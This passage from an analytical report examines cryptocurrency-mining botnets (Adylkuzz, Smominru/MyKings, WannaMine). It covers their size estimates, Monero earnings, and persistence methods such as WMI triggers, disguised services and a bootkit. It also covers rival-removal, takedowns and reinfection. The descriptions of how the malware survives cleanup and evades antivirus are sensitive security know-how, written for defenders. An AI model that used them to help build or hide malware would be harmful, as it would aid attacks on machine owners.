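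Estimates of Adylkuzz's size use the same kind of reasoning. An early figure of "hundreds of thousands" of infected machines was not a count. Proofpoint later wrote that Smominru was "likely twice the size of Adylkuzz", based on their hash rates rather than their numbers of hosts. Halving Smominru's 526,000 hosts would give Adylkuzz about 263,000, which fits the early estimate. This assumes that the average host mined equally fast in both botnets, although one may have had more servers. It also leaves out the Adylkuzz payment addresses that Proofpoint had not found, so the botnet could have been larger.

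Neither Avast's count of 92,000 blocked Adylkuzz attacks nor its later figure for MyKings shows how many machines the botnets held. Avast's *The King is Dead, Long Live MyKings!* reports that between the start of 2020 and October 2021 the company protected more than 144,000 users from one part of the malware, which detects when a user copies a payment address and swaps it for one belonging to the criminals. These were users whose security software worked, so although the campaign was still reaching many people in 2021, the number of hosts could have been much larger or smaller.

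WannaMine's size is even less well documented. SecurityWeek mentioned the worm alongside Smominru without giving a size, and CrowdStrike described cases at individual clients. If anyone has made a worldwide count, it has not become a standard reference the way the figure of 526,000 has for Smominru. WannaMine did severe damage inside some companies, but that doesn't show that it held as many machines as Smominru.

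### The figures compared

All the rows below except the last are for Smominru. Only the 2020 figure of about 40,000 is explicitly a count of hosts at one time, though Mertens's two-day count is probably close to a simultaneous count.

| Figure | Source and method | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 526,000 | Proofpoint, abuse.ch and Shadowserver; sinkhole | January 2018, about four weeks at most | Hosts that contacted the sinkhole; possibly addresses |
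| About 1 million | Netlab researcher quoted by BleepingComputer; method unknown | January 2018 | Estimated hosts |
| More than 2,400 | 360 Netlab, reported by SecurityWeek | January 2018 | Addresses used to scan and spread, not victims |
| 35,984 | Mertens; file names on the attackers' server | Two days around the start of 2019 | Addresses |
| 84,683 | IBM X-Force; uploads to the attackers' server | 11 days in early 2019 | Addresses; link to Smominru likely but unconfirmed |
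| 90,000 | Harpaz; records on one of the attackers' servers | August 2019 | Machines infected over a period |
| About 43,900, plus 10,973 | Szappanos; infected machines that Sophos observed | Late 2019; exact period unclear | Public addresses, plus internal ones |
| About 40,000 | Sophos; method unknown | First months of 2020 | Hosts at one time |
| More than 175,000 | Sophos; method unknown | January to about May 2020 | Hosts over a period |
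| More than 50,000 | FreeBuf; inferred from hash rate | October 2020 | Estimated mining hosts |
| More than 144,000 | Avast; customer data | January 2020 to October 2021 | Users protected from one part of the malware |
| More than 92,000 (Adylkuzz) | Avast; customer data | Late April to 18 May 2017 | Blocked attacks |

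## What they earned and how much mining that took

A mining pool pays for work done, so its payments show both how much mining a botnet did and how much its operators earned. Smominru's payments in January 2018 were small for a botnet of 526,000 hosts. Either most of those hosts did very little mining, or far fewer than that were mining at any one time.

### Payments to the known addresses

Proofpoint looked up three of Adylkuzz's payment addresses in May 2017. One had received just over $22,000 before mining to it stopped, another just over $7,000, and a third more than $14,000. Together they had received about $43,000, and the botnet probably had other addresses.

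Smominru earned much more. By late January 2018 its operators had mined about 8,900 XMR, which Proofpoint valued at $2.8 million to $3.6 million, and were mining about 24 XMR, or $8,500, a day. CyberScoop's *Monero mining botnet 'Smominru' earns hackers $3.6 million* and IBTimes UK's *What is Smominru?* both wrongly gave the 24 XMR as a weekly figure, while Threatpost reported it as daily. At 24 XMR a week, mining 8,900 XMR would have taken seven years, and Monero was less than four years old.

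The daily rate had been higher in the autumn. One of Smominru's addresses received about 6,800 XMR between some point in September 2017 and 13 January 2018, or 50 to 65 XMR a day. The rate could have fallen to 24 XMR without the botnet losing half its machines, because a miner's income depends on its share of all Monero mining. crypto.news' *Monero's Scheduled Upgrade to Soon Reveal the Extent of 'Secretive' ASIC Mining* describes a massive rise in total mining towards the end of 2017, which would have reduced the number of coins the same hosts earned each day. Monero's developers suspected that some miners were secretly using new specialised chips. The pool's ban on one of Smominru's addresses in January may also have reduced the rate.

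The dollar values are less reliable than the amounts of Monero. Proofpoint valued all 8,900 XMR at the price in one week of January 2018, about $315 to $405 a coin. In May 2017 a coin was worth about $27, so operators who sold coins as they mined them would have made much less.

In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) valued each payment at that day's exchange rate where they could find it. One group of criminals in their data had mined 32,886 XMR worth about $53,000, while another had mined 22,520 XMR worth about $5 million because Monero's price was far higher at the time. Even these values are estimates of income, because outsiders do not know when, or whether, the criminals sold their coins.

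By late 2019 the botnet was mining nearly 5 XMR a day, worth about $300. Szappanos blamed the lower income mainly on Monero's price and wrote that the botnet's activity had not decreased. The price had fallen to about a sixth of its January 2018 level, but the amount of Monero mined each day had also fallen, to about a fifth. Part of the drop in the amount mined came from Monero's block reward, which shrinks over time. Szappanos's estimate seems to cover only one payment address, and he mentions another that was still active, so the botnet may have mined more.

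The operators kept their software up to date. Monero's developers changed the mining puzzle three times between April 2018 and March 2019 to make specialised mining chips useless. After each change, an outdated miner still used the victim's processor but earned nothing. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that about 72 percent of the campaigns they tracked stopped at the April 2018 change. One of the miners that Szappanos examined was built on 9 March 2019, the day of the third change.

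| Payment address | Period | Monero received | Value when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adylkuzz, three addresses | To mid-May 2017 | Not stated | Just over $22,000, just over $7,000 and over $14,000 |
| Smominru | Before May to September 2017 | About 2,000 XMR | Part of the $2.8–3.6 million |
| Smominru | September 2017 to 13 January 2018 | About 6,800 XMR | Part of the $2.8–3.6 million |
| MyKings (Smominru) | To 29 July 2019 | 1,077 XMR | $83,358 |
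| MyKings (Smominru) | Still active in late 2019 | About 200 XMR | $10,400 |

The table leaves out most of 2018 and early 2019, when the operators were using addresses whose totals these reports do not give.

Smominru was large but not the highest earner among mining botnets. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil identified 2,235 Monero campaigns that had together mined about 741,000 XMR, and the ten largest had each mined more than 20,000. The largest, which they named Freebuf, had mined over 163,000 XMR since June 2016. According to one pool, 5,352 network addresses had been mining to one of Freebuf's seven payment addresses and 8,099 to another. Freebuf may have had hosts elsewhere, but it probably earned many times as much as Smominru with a much smaller botnet. It benefited from starting before total mining rose at the end of 2017.

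### Income per host

At $8,500 a day across 526,000 hosts, the average host earned about 1.6 cents a day, or $6 a year. In late 2019, $300 a day across about 45,000 hosts came to 0.7 cents per host per day, or less than $2.50 a year.

The average host earned more than twice as much Monero in 2019 as in January 2018, about 0.00011 XMR a day against 0.00005. These figures don't support the conclusion that each host was doing less work in 2019. Proofpoint's count also probably includes more machines that had stopped mining, which makes the income per host look too low.

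Both figures are far below what people expected a hijacked computer to earn. According to CyberScoop, Cisco Talos estimated in early 2018 that a typical PC could mine about 28 cents' worth of Monero a day, and that a large botnet could therefore earn up to $100 million a year. That would take about a million PCs mining nonstop. Proofpoint counted more than half that many hosts in Smominru, but in January 2018 the botnet was earning at a rate of about $3.1 million a year, as much as about 30,000 PCs would earn at 28 cents a day each.

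### From Monero mined to machines at work

The 24 XMR a day can also be turned into a number of calculations per second, which gives a check on the host count that does not depend on Monero's price. The calculation has four steps:

1. Monero adds a block about every two minutes, as Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, which makes 720 blocks a day. The reward was 7.58 XMR per block in May 2017, and Monero's issuing schedule puts it at roughly 5.3 XMR by the end of January 2018. Miners were therefore sharing about 3,800 XMR a day.
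2. Smominru's 24 XMR was about 0.63 percent of that, so it was doing about 0.63 percent of all Monero mining.
3. All miners together were making at most about 1,030 million attempts per second. This is CryptoSlate's figure for April 2018, just before the puzzle changed. Smominru's share of it is 6.5 million attempts per second.
4. Divided among 526,000 hosts, that is about 12 attempts per second each.

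Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues measured how fast ordinary processors could do the same calculation inside a web browser in *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018). A single core of an Intel desktop or laptop processor made 21 to 23 attempts per second. Whole processors made between 35 and 115, and the researchers assumed 80 for an average one. The average Smominru host was therefore doing about half the work of one core, or 15 percent of the work of a whole processor. Installed miners run faster than miners in a web page, so the true shares were probably lower.

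The total hash rate is the weakest number in the calculation, because it comes from more than two months after Proofpoint's report. It seems sound for April. CryptoSlate reports that the rate fell to 158 million hashes per second when the puzzle changed, and CryptoGlobe's *Monero's hashrate drops over 80% after ASIC resisting hard fork* (2018) found about 907 million mining a rival coin that had kept the old puzzle. Together these come close to the 1,030 million from before the change. But the total had been rising and was probably lower in January, in which case Smominru's hash rate would have been lower too.

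The ban on Smominru's address creates an error in the other direction. Proofpoint thought the operators might have lost a third of the botnet when the address was banned. If the 24 XMR a day was mined after that loss, the botnet may have been mining about 36 XMR a day when the sinkhole was counting hosts.

| Assumption | Smominru's attempts per second | Per host, if 526,000 | Average processors needed, at 80 each |
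|---|---|---|---|
| 24 XMR a day, total hash rate as in April 2018 | 6.5 million | 12 | 81,000 |
| 24 XMR a day, total hash rate half as high | 3.2 million | 6 | 40,000 |
| 36 XMR a day, total hash rate as in April 2018 | 9.7 million | 18 | 121,000 |

In every case the average host did less work than one core of the processors that Musch and colleagues tested. The 526,000 machines cannot all have been mining at full speed all day. About 40,000 to 120,000 average processors would have been enough, or fewer going by Cisco Talos's figure for a typical PC. The number would be higher if the operators had other payment addresses that Proofpoint never found.

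The gap may have arisen because owners cleaned some hosts before the count ended or the sinkhole counted others twice. Some machines were probably also switched off for part of the day, although this matters less for servers.

An infected machine could also contact the sinkhole without mining. One miner that Szappanos found in the botnet in 2019 shut itself down on any computer with fewer than two processors. Szappanos thought the operators added this check because weaker machines were not worth using.

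The operators may also have limited the miner's processor use. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil describe miners that run only when the computer is idle, or slow down when the owner opens a program that shows processor use. The copy of Adylkuzz that Proofpoint recorded ran on a single thread, which keeps at most one core busy. It is unclear whether Smominru's miner had a similar limit in January 2018. If it did, most of the 526,000 hosts could have been mining, each on one slow core.

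Old hardware probably also explains part of the gap, because mining speed depends partly on the size of the processor's cache. In tests by Musch and colleagues, a laptop processor with 4 megabytes of cache made 35 attempts per second, and a desktop processor with 8 megabytes made 115. Many of Smominru's victims ran old versions of Windows, so their processors were probably old too.

We can't tell from the payments alone which explanation is right, because 80,000 machines mining at full speed would have earned the same amount as half a million each mining a little. It seems most likely that both counts are roughly right but measure different things, with Proofpoint's 526,000 covering all the machines that contacted its sinkhole and a much smaller number doing most of the mining.

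### Avast's $24.7 million

The largest sum linked to the botnet is $24.7 million, from Avast's report of October 2021. The Record's *A malware botnet has made more than $24.7 million since 2019* described this as the botnet's earnings, but little if any of it came from mining Monero.

Avast found that about 132 bitcoins worth $6.6 million, 2,158 ether worth $7.4 million, and 44.6 million Dogecoins worth $10.7 million had passed through the criminals' accounts. These figures leave out Monero because outsiders cannot look up payments to a Monero address in the same way.

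Most of the money seems to have been stolen by the program that replaces a copied payment address with one of the criminals' own. A user who does not check the pasted address sends them the money. Szappanos described this program in 2019, when the addresses he knew of had received no more than a few dollars. Avast examined newer copies and extended the list from 49 addresses to more than 1,300. It also found comments from people who had paid one of the addresses and wanted their money back.

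Avast thought part of the $24.7 million came from mining, because the miners and the address-swapping program sometimes used the same addresses. However, the shared address that Avast traced in detail was a Monero address, which the total leaves out. The Record reports that Avast's researchers attributed the vast majority of the money to the swapping. Mining could hardly have earned that much, since at the late-2019 rate of $300 a day it would have taken the operators more than 200 years.

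Even as a measure of theft, the figure is rough. Avast warned that some of the money in the accounts may not have come from MyKings. The figure probably also overstates what the coins were worth when the criminals received them. It values bitcoins at about $50,000 each, roughly the October 2021 price, and coins that arrived in 2019 were worth much less then. On the other hand, Avast counted only three of the more than 20 cryptocurrencies that the program could steal, and it could not estimate how much the criminals made when the program diverted trades of video-game items on the gaming platform Steam.

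## How the malware stayed on a machine

Each infected computer earned so little that it was worthwhile only if it mined for months, but a miner stops when the computer restarts. The operators therefore had to make Windows start their software again after every restart, and preferably even after the owner had tried to delete it.

Windows has many features that start programs automatically, because ordinary software needs them. Adylkuzz, WannaMine and Smominru all misused these features, but differed in how many they used at once and how well they hid this.

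### Adylkuzz: one disguised service

Adylkuzz registered itself as a Windows service, a background program that Windows starts without anyone signing in. According to SonicWall, it copied itself into the Windows fonts folder, which few people have reason to open. Commands that Proofpoint recorded on an infected test machine show that the malware's files had names similar to those of Windows' own update and installer programs, and that it marked one of them as a hidden system file. It also added firewall rules labelled as if they belonged to the Chrome browser and a hardware driver.

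These disguises might fool a person reading a list of services, but antivirus software could still check the program files on the disk. Avast said on 18 May 2017 that it detected every known version. Neither SonicWall nor Proofpoint described a second way for Adylkuzz to come back, so deleting the service and its files probably removed it.

One of the malware's scripts seemed to stop Windows Update, although Proofpoint marked that reading with a question mark. If it did, the computer would not have received Microsoft's patch automatically and might still have been easy to infect again.

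Adylkuzz blocked port 445 to keep other attackers out, which also stopped the machine from sharing files and printers. This was the most noticeable sign of infection, and CCIRC listed lost access to shared resources among the symptoms. People in an office would soon notice that they couldn't reach a file server. On a home PC that shared nothing, Avast expected the owner to notice only that the machine was a little slower.

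### WannaMine: scripts inside WMI

WMI, the Windows tool that WannaMine used, lets administrators set a script to run when a particular event occurs, such as a disk filling up. Each instruction consists of a filter that describes the event, a consumer that specifies the action, and a binding that connects the two. Windows stores all three in WMI's database and keeps applying them after a restart. Creating them requires administrator rights, which EternalBlue gives an attacker.

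The version of WannaMine that Cybereason investigated in 2018 started itself this way and also kept its scripts in the database as encoded text, along with Mimikatz, stolen login details and a list of machines vulnerable to EternalBlue. When the event occurred, a short script read the text from the database, decoded it and ran it in PowerShell. The miner also ran inside PowerShell, so no separate mining program appeared in the list of running processes.

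Researchers call malware like this fileless, although WMI's database is on the disk and the version that Cybereason examined also built a small network-scanning program on each host, with a new random name each time. Antivirus software that looked mainly for malicious program files still had little to find, because the database and PowerShell are legitimate parts of Windows. Red Canary's *Cryptomining Enabled by Native Windows Tools* describes a similar miner on more than 100 machines at one organisation. Fileless malware usually keeps its scripts in the registry, where Windows stores its settings. Red Canary found scripts stored in WMI rarer and harder for defenders to inspect and remove.

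Help Net Security's *Attackers disrupt business operations through stealthy crypto mining* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that organisations would find WannaMine "difficult, if not impossible" to block without next-generation antivirus software. CrowdStrike sells such software, and defenders had other ways to find the worm. Cybereason, for example, searched for WMI triggers across the whole organisation it was investigating and found them on many machines.

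WannaMine was also easy to notice while it was running. Cybereason saw hundreds of PowerShell processes using processor time and connecting to mining pools. Nothing in the commands that started them suggested mining, but hundreds of copies of an administrator's tool running at once would look strange on almost any computer. The malware also changed the power settings to keep the machine awake.

To clean such a machine, a defender has to delete the trigger and the stored scripts and stop the PowerShell processes. The defender also has to change passwords, because other infected machines may have copies of the stolen login details.

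By 2019 one version of WannaMine was storing itself in ordinary files again. CrowdStrike's *Weeding out WannaMine v4.0* describes malware that kept the leaked exploits in a folder and the miner in its own program file, and started itself through a single service. Version 3 had used the same service name on every machine, so defenders could search for it, but version 4 built the name at random from a list of words. It also falsified the creation date of the service's file. On one Windows 7 machine, a file compiled in 2019 appeared to date from 2009.

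The malicious service ran inside a process that Windows uses to run its own services. On Windows 7, many services share one such process, and killing it could make the computer unstable, so CrowdStrike advised stopping only the malicious service. Defenders then had to delete the service, its file, the miner, the folder of exploits and one registry entry, but did not have to reinstall Windows. The service was disguised as part of Windows, but its settings gave its location in a different form from that of genuine Windows services, and VirusTotal had no record of its file, which is unusual for a real Windows component.

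AhnLab described a fileless WannaMine in August 2019, so both designs were in use around the same time. Either the operators ran both or more than one group used the code. The second explanation is plausible because Cybereason found most of the main script came word for word from public repositories, where other criminals could get it too.

### MyKings: many ways back

Smominru, which several companies call MyKings, also used WMI at first. The miner that Trend Micro described in 2017 had a WMI timer that ran a script every three hours. The script contacted one of the attackers' servers to get the addresses of other servers and of the files to download. The operators could change what every host installed by editing a page on their server. Trend Micro warned that capturing a computer's memory would often miss this kind of malware, since the script might not be running at that moment. In January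 2018 Proofpoint still thought it unusual for a miner to use WMI.

Szappanos traced how the operators added other methods. A very early version of their main setup script, from about June 2017, did little except change firewall rules. A later one created scheduled tasks, and by late 2019 the script started a few dozen processes as it downloaded and installed components. According to Szappanos and Harpaz, the malware could by then leave all of these on one machine:

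- scheduled tasks that ran at startup, some of which downloaded the miner and a backdoor again
- a startup entry in the registry that fetched and ran a script from the attackers' server
- a WMI trigger that ran every three hours, although not every copy of the malware installed one
- Windows services, including one for the worm module
- on database servers, jobs in the database program's own scheduler, some of which ran every 30 minutes
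- an extra administrator account
- a bootkit

Most of these contacted a server and downloaded the other components. Szappanos concluded that even if a defender removed most of the malware, the remaining parts could fully restore it. If someone deletes the miner, the scheduled tasks and the extra account but misses the WMI trigger, the trigger downloads the setup programs again within three hours, and they recreate the tasks and reinstall the bootkit. Some of the repeat infections that Harpaz counted may have been hosts reinfecting themselves in this way.

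The database jobs were especially easy to miss because they are part of the database program rather than Windows and do not appear in Windows' list of scheduled tasks.

However, the parts that survived a cleanup generally held server addresses rather than a full copy of the malware, so they couldn't restore anything without reaching a server. The operators prepared for this by having the bootkit download a list of six servers. A defender could use the same weakness by disconnecting the machine from the network before cleaning it.

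In May 2019, Trend Micro began monitoring an electronics company in the Asia-Pacific region and found suspicious activity related to EternalBlue on its network, which turned out to come from MyKings. The infection dated from 2017, so the malware had been there for at least 16 months. It was hard to remove because it used WMI, the registry, scheduled tasks and a bootkit together. It also combined a backdoor, a trojan and a miner, which could have led an inexperienced analyst to suspect several unrelated attackers.

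MyKings was easier to notice because it had so many parts. Harpaz published a script that checked for its traces, and noted that defenders could also look for the extra administrator account or three particular files. MyKings was probably easier to spot than WannaMine but harder to remove completely.

### The bootkit

When a computer starts, it runs a short piece of code from the beginning of the disk that begins the process of loading Windows. A bootkit changes this code so that the malware runs before Windows and any security software. Szappanos dates the first versions of the MyKings bootkit installer to June 2018 and its heavy use to early 2019.

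Analysts describe the change to the disk differently. Zscaler, a security company that examined the bootkit in 2018, found that it moved the original startup code from the first sector of the disk to the second and put its own code in the first. In the versions Szappanos examined, the malware left the original boot sector unchanged and replaced the code after it. The operators may have changed the design, or the two companies may have labelled the same parts of the disk differently. In both accounts, the malicious code ran every time the computer started.

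The bootkit then shut down security products on a built-in list and took device names that some of them needed in order to load. After that it contacted the attackers' servers and downloaded the programs that installed everything else.

A bootkit's code is stored outside ordinary files, so deleting files does not remove it. A defender has to restore the disk's startup code, preferably after starting the computer from a clean external drive so that the bootkit is not running.

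Zscaler also found that the bootkit skipped disks with the newer GPT layout. Computers sold with Windows 8 or later generally use GPT, while many older ones do not. This limitation probably mattered little to the operators in 2019, because most of their hosts still ran older versions of Windows.

The bootkit was easiest to detect during installation, when it had to write directly to the start of the disk. Ordinary programs rarely do this, and Szappanos saw the write in the logs of a test system. Once installed, the bootkit left little for a file scanner to find, although its downloads at each restart could still show up in network records.

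| Campaign | Method | What survived a restart | What a defender had to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adylkuzz, 2017 | One disguised service | The service and its files | The service, its files and the firewall rules |
| WannaMine, 2018 | WMI trigger, with scripts stored in WMI and run in PowerShell | The trigger and the stored scripts | Both of these and the running PowerShell processes; stolen passwords also needed changing |
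| WannaMine 4.0, 2019 | One service with a varying name and a false file date | The service, the miner and the exploits | All of these and a registry entry |
| MyKings, 2017 | WMI timer that ran a script every three hours | The timer and the script | Both of these, the backdoor and the miner |
| MyKings, late 2019 | Scheduled tasks, WMI trigger, startup entry, services, database jobs, administrator account and bootkit | All of them, and most could download the rest | All of them, including the changed startup code on the disk |

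### Keeping rivals out

Two miners on one computer share its processor, so each earns less. Many criminals were looking for the same unpatched machines. The operators therefore tried to remove any malware already there and to stop more from arriving.

MyKings was the most thorough at removing rival malware. Its setup script ended the processes of other miners, deleted their files, scheduled tasks and startup entries, and removed user accounts that other groups had probably created. Szappanos noted that, apart from MyKings itself, the system was cleaner after the infection than before. Harpaz adds that on database servers MyKings changed the passwords of more than two dozen accounts that rivals had set up, which locked the rivals out.

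Some of the deleted software belonged to the MyKings operators themselves. Harpaz lists database jobs that the malware removed and attributes them to other campaigns, but Szappanos links one job's name to MyKings. Older copies of their miner probably still had payment addresses that mining pools had blocked, so they would have used the processor without earning anything.

WannaMine used a simpler method to stop competing miners. The version Cybereason analyzed ended any process connected to one of three network ports that mining pools commonly use, while its own miner used a different port. This would have stopped many competing miners, and other versions of WannaMine that used the usual ports, without the operators needing to know their names. The malware also deleted other WMI bindings, including any that MyKings had left.

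Other criminals did the same to MyKings. In August 2019 Trend Micro found a version of GhostMiner, another fileless Monero miner, that altered files used by MyKings, PCASTLE and several other mining campaigns.

Adylkuzz and MyKings both blocked port 445 to keep new attackers out, and MyKings also blocked four related ports. Remote desktop and Microsoft's database program normally use other ports, so a rival who guessed a password could probably still get in, although Szappanos thought the blocking would prevent reinfection through remote desktop as well as EternalBlue.

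Blocking the port didn't repair the flaw in Windows, so an owner who removed the malware and then unblocked the port to restore file sharing would expose the machine to EternalBlue again unless they had already installed Microsoft's patch.

### Whether Adylkuzz slowed WannaCry

Adylkuzz had been blocking port 445 on infected machines for at least ten days when WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017, so Proofpoint suggested that it may have limited WannaCry's spread. SC Magazine reported that Adylkuzz could even have helped to shut the ransomware down.

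A machine that refused connections on port 445 was safe from WannaCry's attack, so the suggestion makes sense. How much difference blocking the port made depends on how many machines Adylkuzz controlled by 12 May and how many of those WannaCry would otherwise have reached.

Estimates of Adylkuzz's size at the time differed widely. Proofpoint's early statistics suggested that it was larger than WannaCry. AFP's *Another large-scale cyberattack underway* (2017) quotes Robert Holmes, a Proofpoint vice president, as saying both "We don't know how big it is" and that it was much bigger than WannaCry. Symantec's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Miner Is Not The Next WannaCry* (2017), published the same day, reported only a few thousand Adylkuzz infections that month. Symantec attributed the low number to the protection it gave its customers, for whom it had blocked over 44 million attempts to exploit the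 SMB flaw, so its figure is a poor guide to infections on computers without that protection.

Rapid7 (2017), a security company, scanned the internet and found over 800,000 Windows machines that accepted SMB connections. It cited an estimate that up to 30 percent of such systems were confirmed to be vulnerable, or about 240,000 machines. The scan would have missed machines that Adylkuzz had already closed to SMB connections. If Adylkuzz had about 263,000 hosts, as the comparison with Smominru's mining suggests, it had closed roughly half of the vulnerable machines that had been open to the internet. If it had only 5,000, it had closed about 2 percent.

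Closing half of the vulnerable machines to the exploit could have slowed WannaCry considerably in its first hours. The worm tried random internet addresses as well as machines on its host's own network, so it would have taken longer to find each new machine to infect. But Adylkuzz protected only the computers it infected. Any others on the same network were still vulnerable, and WannaCry could enter through any one of them.

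When WannaCry started, it tried to contact a website and shut itself down if the site answered. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) describes how one of the company's researchers stopped the malware by registering the site's unclaimed domain name. The company estimated that WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems by then, and that it reached another 2 to 3 million without locking their files. These estimates depend on assumptions about how many computers share an address and how often people restart them, and the company was assessing its own intervention. But even its count of about 727,000 addresses in roughly two weeks shows that Adylkuzz had left a great many machines open to WannaCry.

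Adylkuzz probably protected some computers from WannaCry and may have slowed it a little, but the domain name had a much larger effect. A more exact estimate would require knowing how often WannaCry tried to attack machines that Adylkuzz had closed to it, and most PCs keep no record of the connections they block.

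## Takedowns, cleanup and reinfection

Defenders can disrupt a mining botnet without touching the infected machines. They can take over the domain names those machines look up, ask hosting companies to shut down the botnet's servers, or ask the mining pool to stop paying the botnet's operators. Proofpoint tried all three against Smominru in January 2018, and the botnet lost about a third of its mining power but continued to operate.

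### The action against Smominru in January 2018

Proofpoint and its partners began by sinkholing one of the domains that Smominru's hosts contacted. Proofpoint also asked MineXMR, the pool paying the operators, to ban their payment address. MineXMR did so several days after the operation began, probably around 13 January, the last day Proofpoint gives for the old address.

The operators soon registered new domain names, and from 14 January they mined to a new address on the same pool. Smominru's hash rate then climbed back to about two thirds of its earlier level. Proofpoint thought the operators might have lost control of the remaining third of the botnet.

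The ban had little lasting effect because Monero addresses are free to create. The operators' main difficulty was getting the new address to all their hosts, since a host had to reach one of their servers to receive it. The sinkhole had captured only one of the botnet's server names, so most hosts probably had another to fall back on. The third that dropped out may have been hosts that relied on the sinkholed name. They were still infected, and some may have kept mining for the banned address, which slowed the computer without earning anyone money.

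Taking over a domain name leaves the server behind it running. Proofpoint's list of the botnet's servers gives the same network address for the sinkholed name and for another name ending in 0115, which looks like a date, 15 January. If so, the operators kept their server and gave it a new name. Shutting down the server would have required help from its hosting company. Proofpoint reported the abuse to SharkTech, which hosted the botnet's command servers, but got no reply.

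The operators lost a third of the botnet's mining power to the ban, worth between $2,800 and $4,250 a day at that month's prices. The range depends on whether Proofpoint's figure of 24 XMR a day dates from before or after the ban. But the operators could make up the loss by infecting more machines. Patrick Wheeler, Proofpoint's director of threat intelligence, told Threatpost that Smominru stood out for its resilience as well as its size and profits.

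### Hosting companies and spare servers

By August 2019 the operators had made takedowns harder. Each of their 20 or more servers held only a few files, and each file directed the infected machine to two or three more servers. Many files were on more than one server, so if a hosting company shut one server down, infected machines could often get the same files elsewhere. Harpaz called the arrangement fairly resistant to takedowns.

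Guardicore emailed reports about the servers to the companies hosting them, which were mostly in the United States, with some in Malaysia and Bulgaria. None replied. Some of the servers later stopped hosting malicious files, so a few companies may have acted without replying, or the operators may have moved the files.

In 2018, Cybereason also found that some of WannaMine's servers were still running although earlier reports had published their addresses. Cybereason put the delay at more than a year, which seems too long because PandaLabs first reported WannaMine at the end of October 2017. But one of the six addresses that Cybereason listed also appears in CrowdStrike's report of January 2018, so the hosting company had had months to act. The hosting companies had not answered Cybereason's emails by the time it published its findings.

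In 2023, an infected machine on a Darktrace customer's network contacted a Smominru server name that Harpaz had published in September 2019. Darktrace did not say whether the criminals still controlled the name or someone else had taken it over. Either way, a company that had blocked the names on Harpaz's list would have stopped that connection three and a half years later.

Sophos found that in 2020 the operators moved almost all of their download domains from many servers to a single network address. One hosting company could then have cut off most of the downloads, at least until the operators pointed the domains at another server.

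The operators had also prepared for such losses. Their updated installer could replace the bootkit's list of servers, and it could give some versions of the miner a new payment address without replacing the program. After another ban like MineXMR's, they would only have had to send a small settings file to the hosts running those versions.

### How long one infection lasted

None of the companies that tracked Smominru published the length of individual infections, but two of Sophos' figures give a rough average. If a hotel always has 100 guests and ten new ones arrive each day, the average guest must stay ten days. The same reasoning works for a botnet whose size is steady:

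average stay = hosts at one time ÷ new infections per day

Sophos estimated that the botnet had about 40,000 hosts at one time in 2020, and counted over 175,000 infected systems "this year". Its article describes infections from January until a drop in May, a period of four to five months. If the 175,000 includes the machines already infected on 1 January, only about 135,000 infections were new.

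| New infections | Period | New infections per day | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175,000 | January to end of April (121 days) | 1,450 | 28 days |
| 175,000 | January to end of May (152 days) | 1,150 | 35 days |
| 135,000 | January to end of April (121 days) | 1,120 | 36 days |
| 135,000 | January to end of May (152 days) | 890 | 45 days |

The average infection therefore lasted roughly one to one and a half months.

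Guardicore's figures for August 2019 suggest a shorter stay. With about 45,000 hosts, the number Sophos observed that autumn, and 4,700 new infections a day, the average would be under ten days. With 2,900 a day, it would be about 16. But this calculation combines two companies' data, and Sophos may have seen only part of the botnet that Guardicore was counting. If Smominru had more than 45,000 hosts in August 2019, they stayed longer. The 2020 estimate is more reliable because both numbers come from Sophos, but it has weaknesses too:

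- The botnet's size may not have been steady. Sophos reported that infections grew during the year and then fell in May.
- If Sophos counted network addresses, as it had in 2019, changes of address would make the estimate too low.
- If Sophos counted each machine once however often it was infected, the result is the total time that a machine spent infected, and each separate infection was shorter.
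- A host can leave the count without anyone cleaning it, for example because its owner switched it off or because rival malware took it over.

The length of infections may also vary widely around the average. If nine out of ten infections lasted ten days and one in ten lasted a year, the average would be about 45 days, the top of the range above, but hardly any infection would last close to that long. On any given day, about four fifths of the infected machines would be ones that stayed infected for a year.

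Some infections lasted far longer than six weeks. Trend Micro estimated that one it found at an electronics company in 2019 was roughly two years old.

Darktrace followed a shorter case at an organisation in the education sector. On 6 March 2023 a database server open to the internet received an unusual number of connections from one outside address and soon began contacting the attackers' servers. On 29 April it downloaded a script that turns off Windows' built-in antivirus, followed by more of the malware. Darktrace first saw it mining on 27 May.

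That server was infected for at least 82 days, and Darktrace saw no mining for nearly all of that time. A sinkhole would have counted it as an infected host from early March, although the server may have earned the operators nothing until the end of May. The customer had Darktrace's detection software but not its product that blocks attacks automatically.

### Cleanup inside organisations

In January 2018 CrowdStrike reported that mining malware had left some companies unable to operate for days or weeks at a time. One client infected with WannaMine lost the use of nearly all its computers. CrowdStrike said the client recovered 80 percent of its operations after installing CrowdStrike's software with the default settings, and 95 percent within a couple of hours of also turning on a feature that blocks malicious scripts.

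CrowdStrike is describing its own product, and the percentages measure how much of the business was working again, not how many machines were clean. Blocking the scripts stops the miner, but WannaMine's stored code and the stolen passwords remain until someone deals with them. CrowdStrike did not say how long that took.

Companies that suffered a visible breakdown probably cleaned up sooner than those that only had slow computers. The electronics company kept working, and nobody there seems to have recognised the infection until Trend Micro began monitoring the network. By then it was hard to reconstruct what the malware had done, because MyKings downloaded most of its components and the operators kept many of them online only briefly. Investigators who arrived two years later could not fetch the files the machine had received in 2017.

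Guardicore found that the worm had reinfected a quarter of Smominru's victims, and Harpaz took this to mean that owners had cleaned their machines without fixing the weakness that let the attackers in. The reinfection rate among cleaned machines must have been higher, because the quarter is a share of all victims, including machines that nobody had tried to clean.

In the attackers' records, a machine where the malware reinstalled itself from leftover parts might look the same as one they had broken into a second time. Removing all of the malware prevents reinstallation, but only a patch or a better password stops a new break-in.

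Harpaz wrote that patching is often complicated in large data centres. He recommended that companies also put fewer servers on the internet and divide their networks so that one infected machine cannot reach all the others. Guardicore contacted the victims it could identify and told them which of their machines had Smominru. An organisation with dozens of infected machines needed that list, since a single machine left infected could attack the rest again.

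### How long the campaigns lasted

MyKings survived attempts to stop it for at least seven years. Researchers date its earliest activity to 2016, Avast found it still active in 2021, and Darktrace saw it on customers' networks from August 2022 until August 2023. Those customers included entertainment, mining, health and transport organisations. Darktrace's cases show that the operators were still infecting machines, but Darktrace did not estimate the botnet's size.

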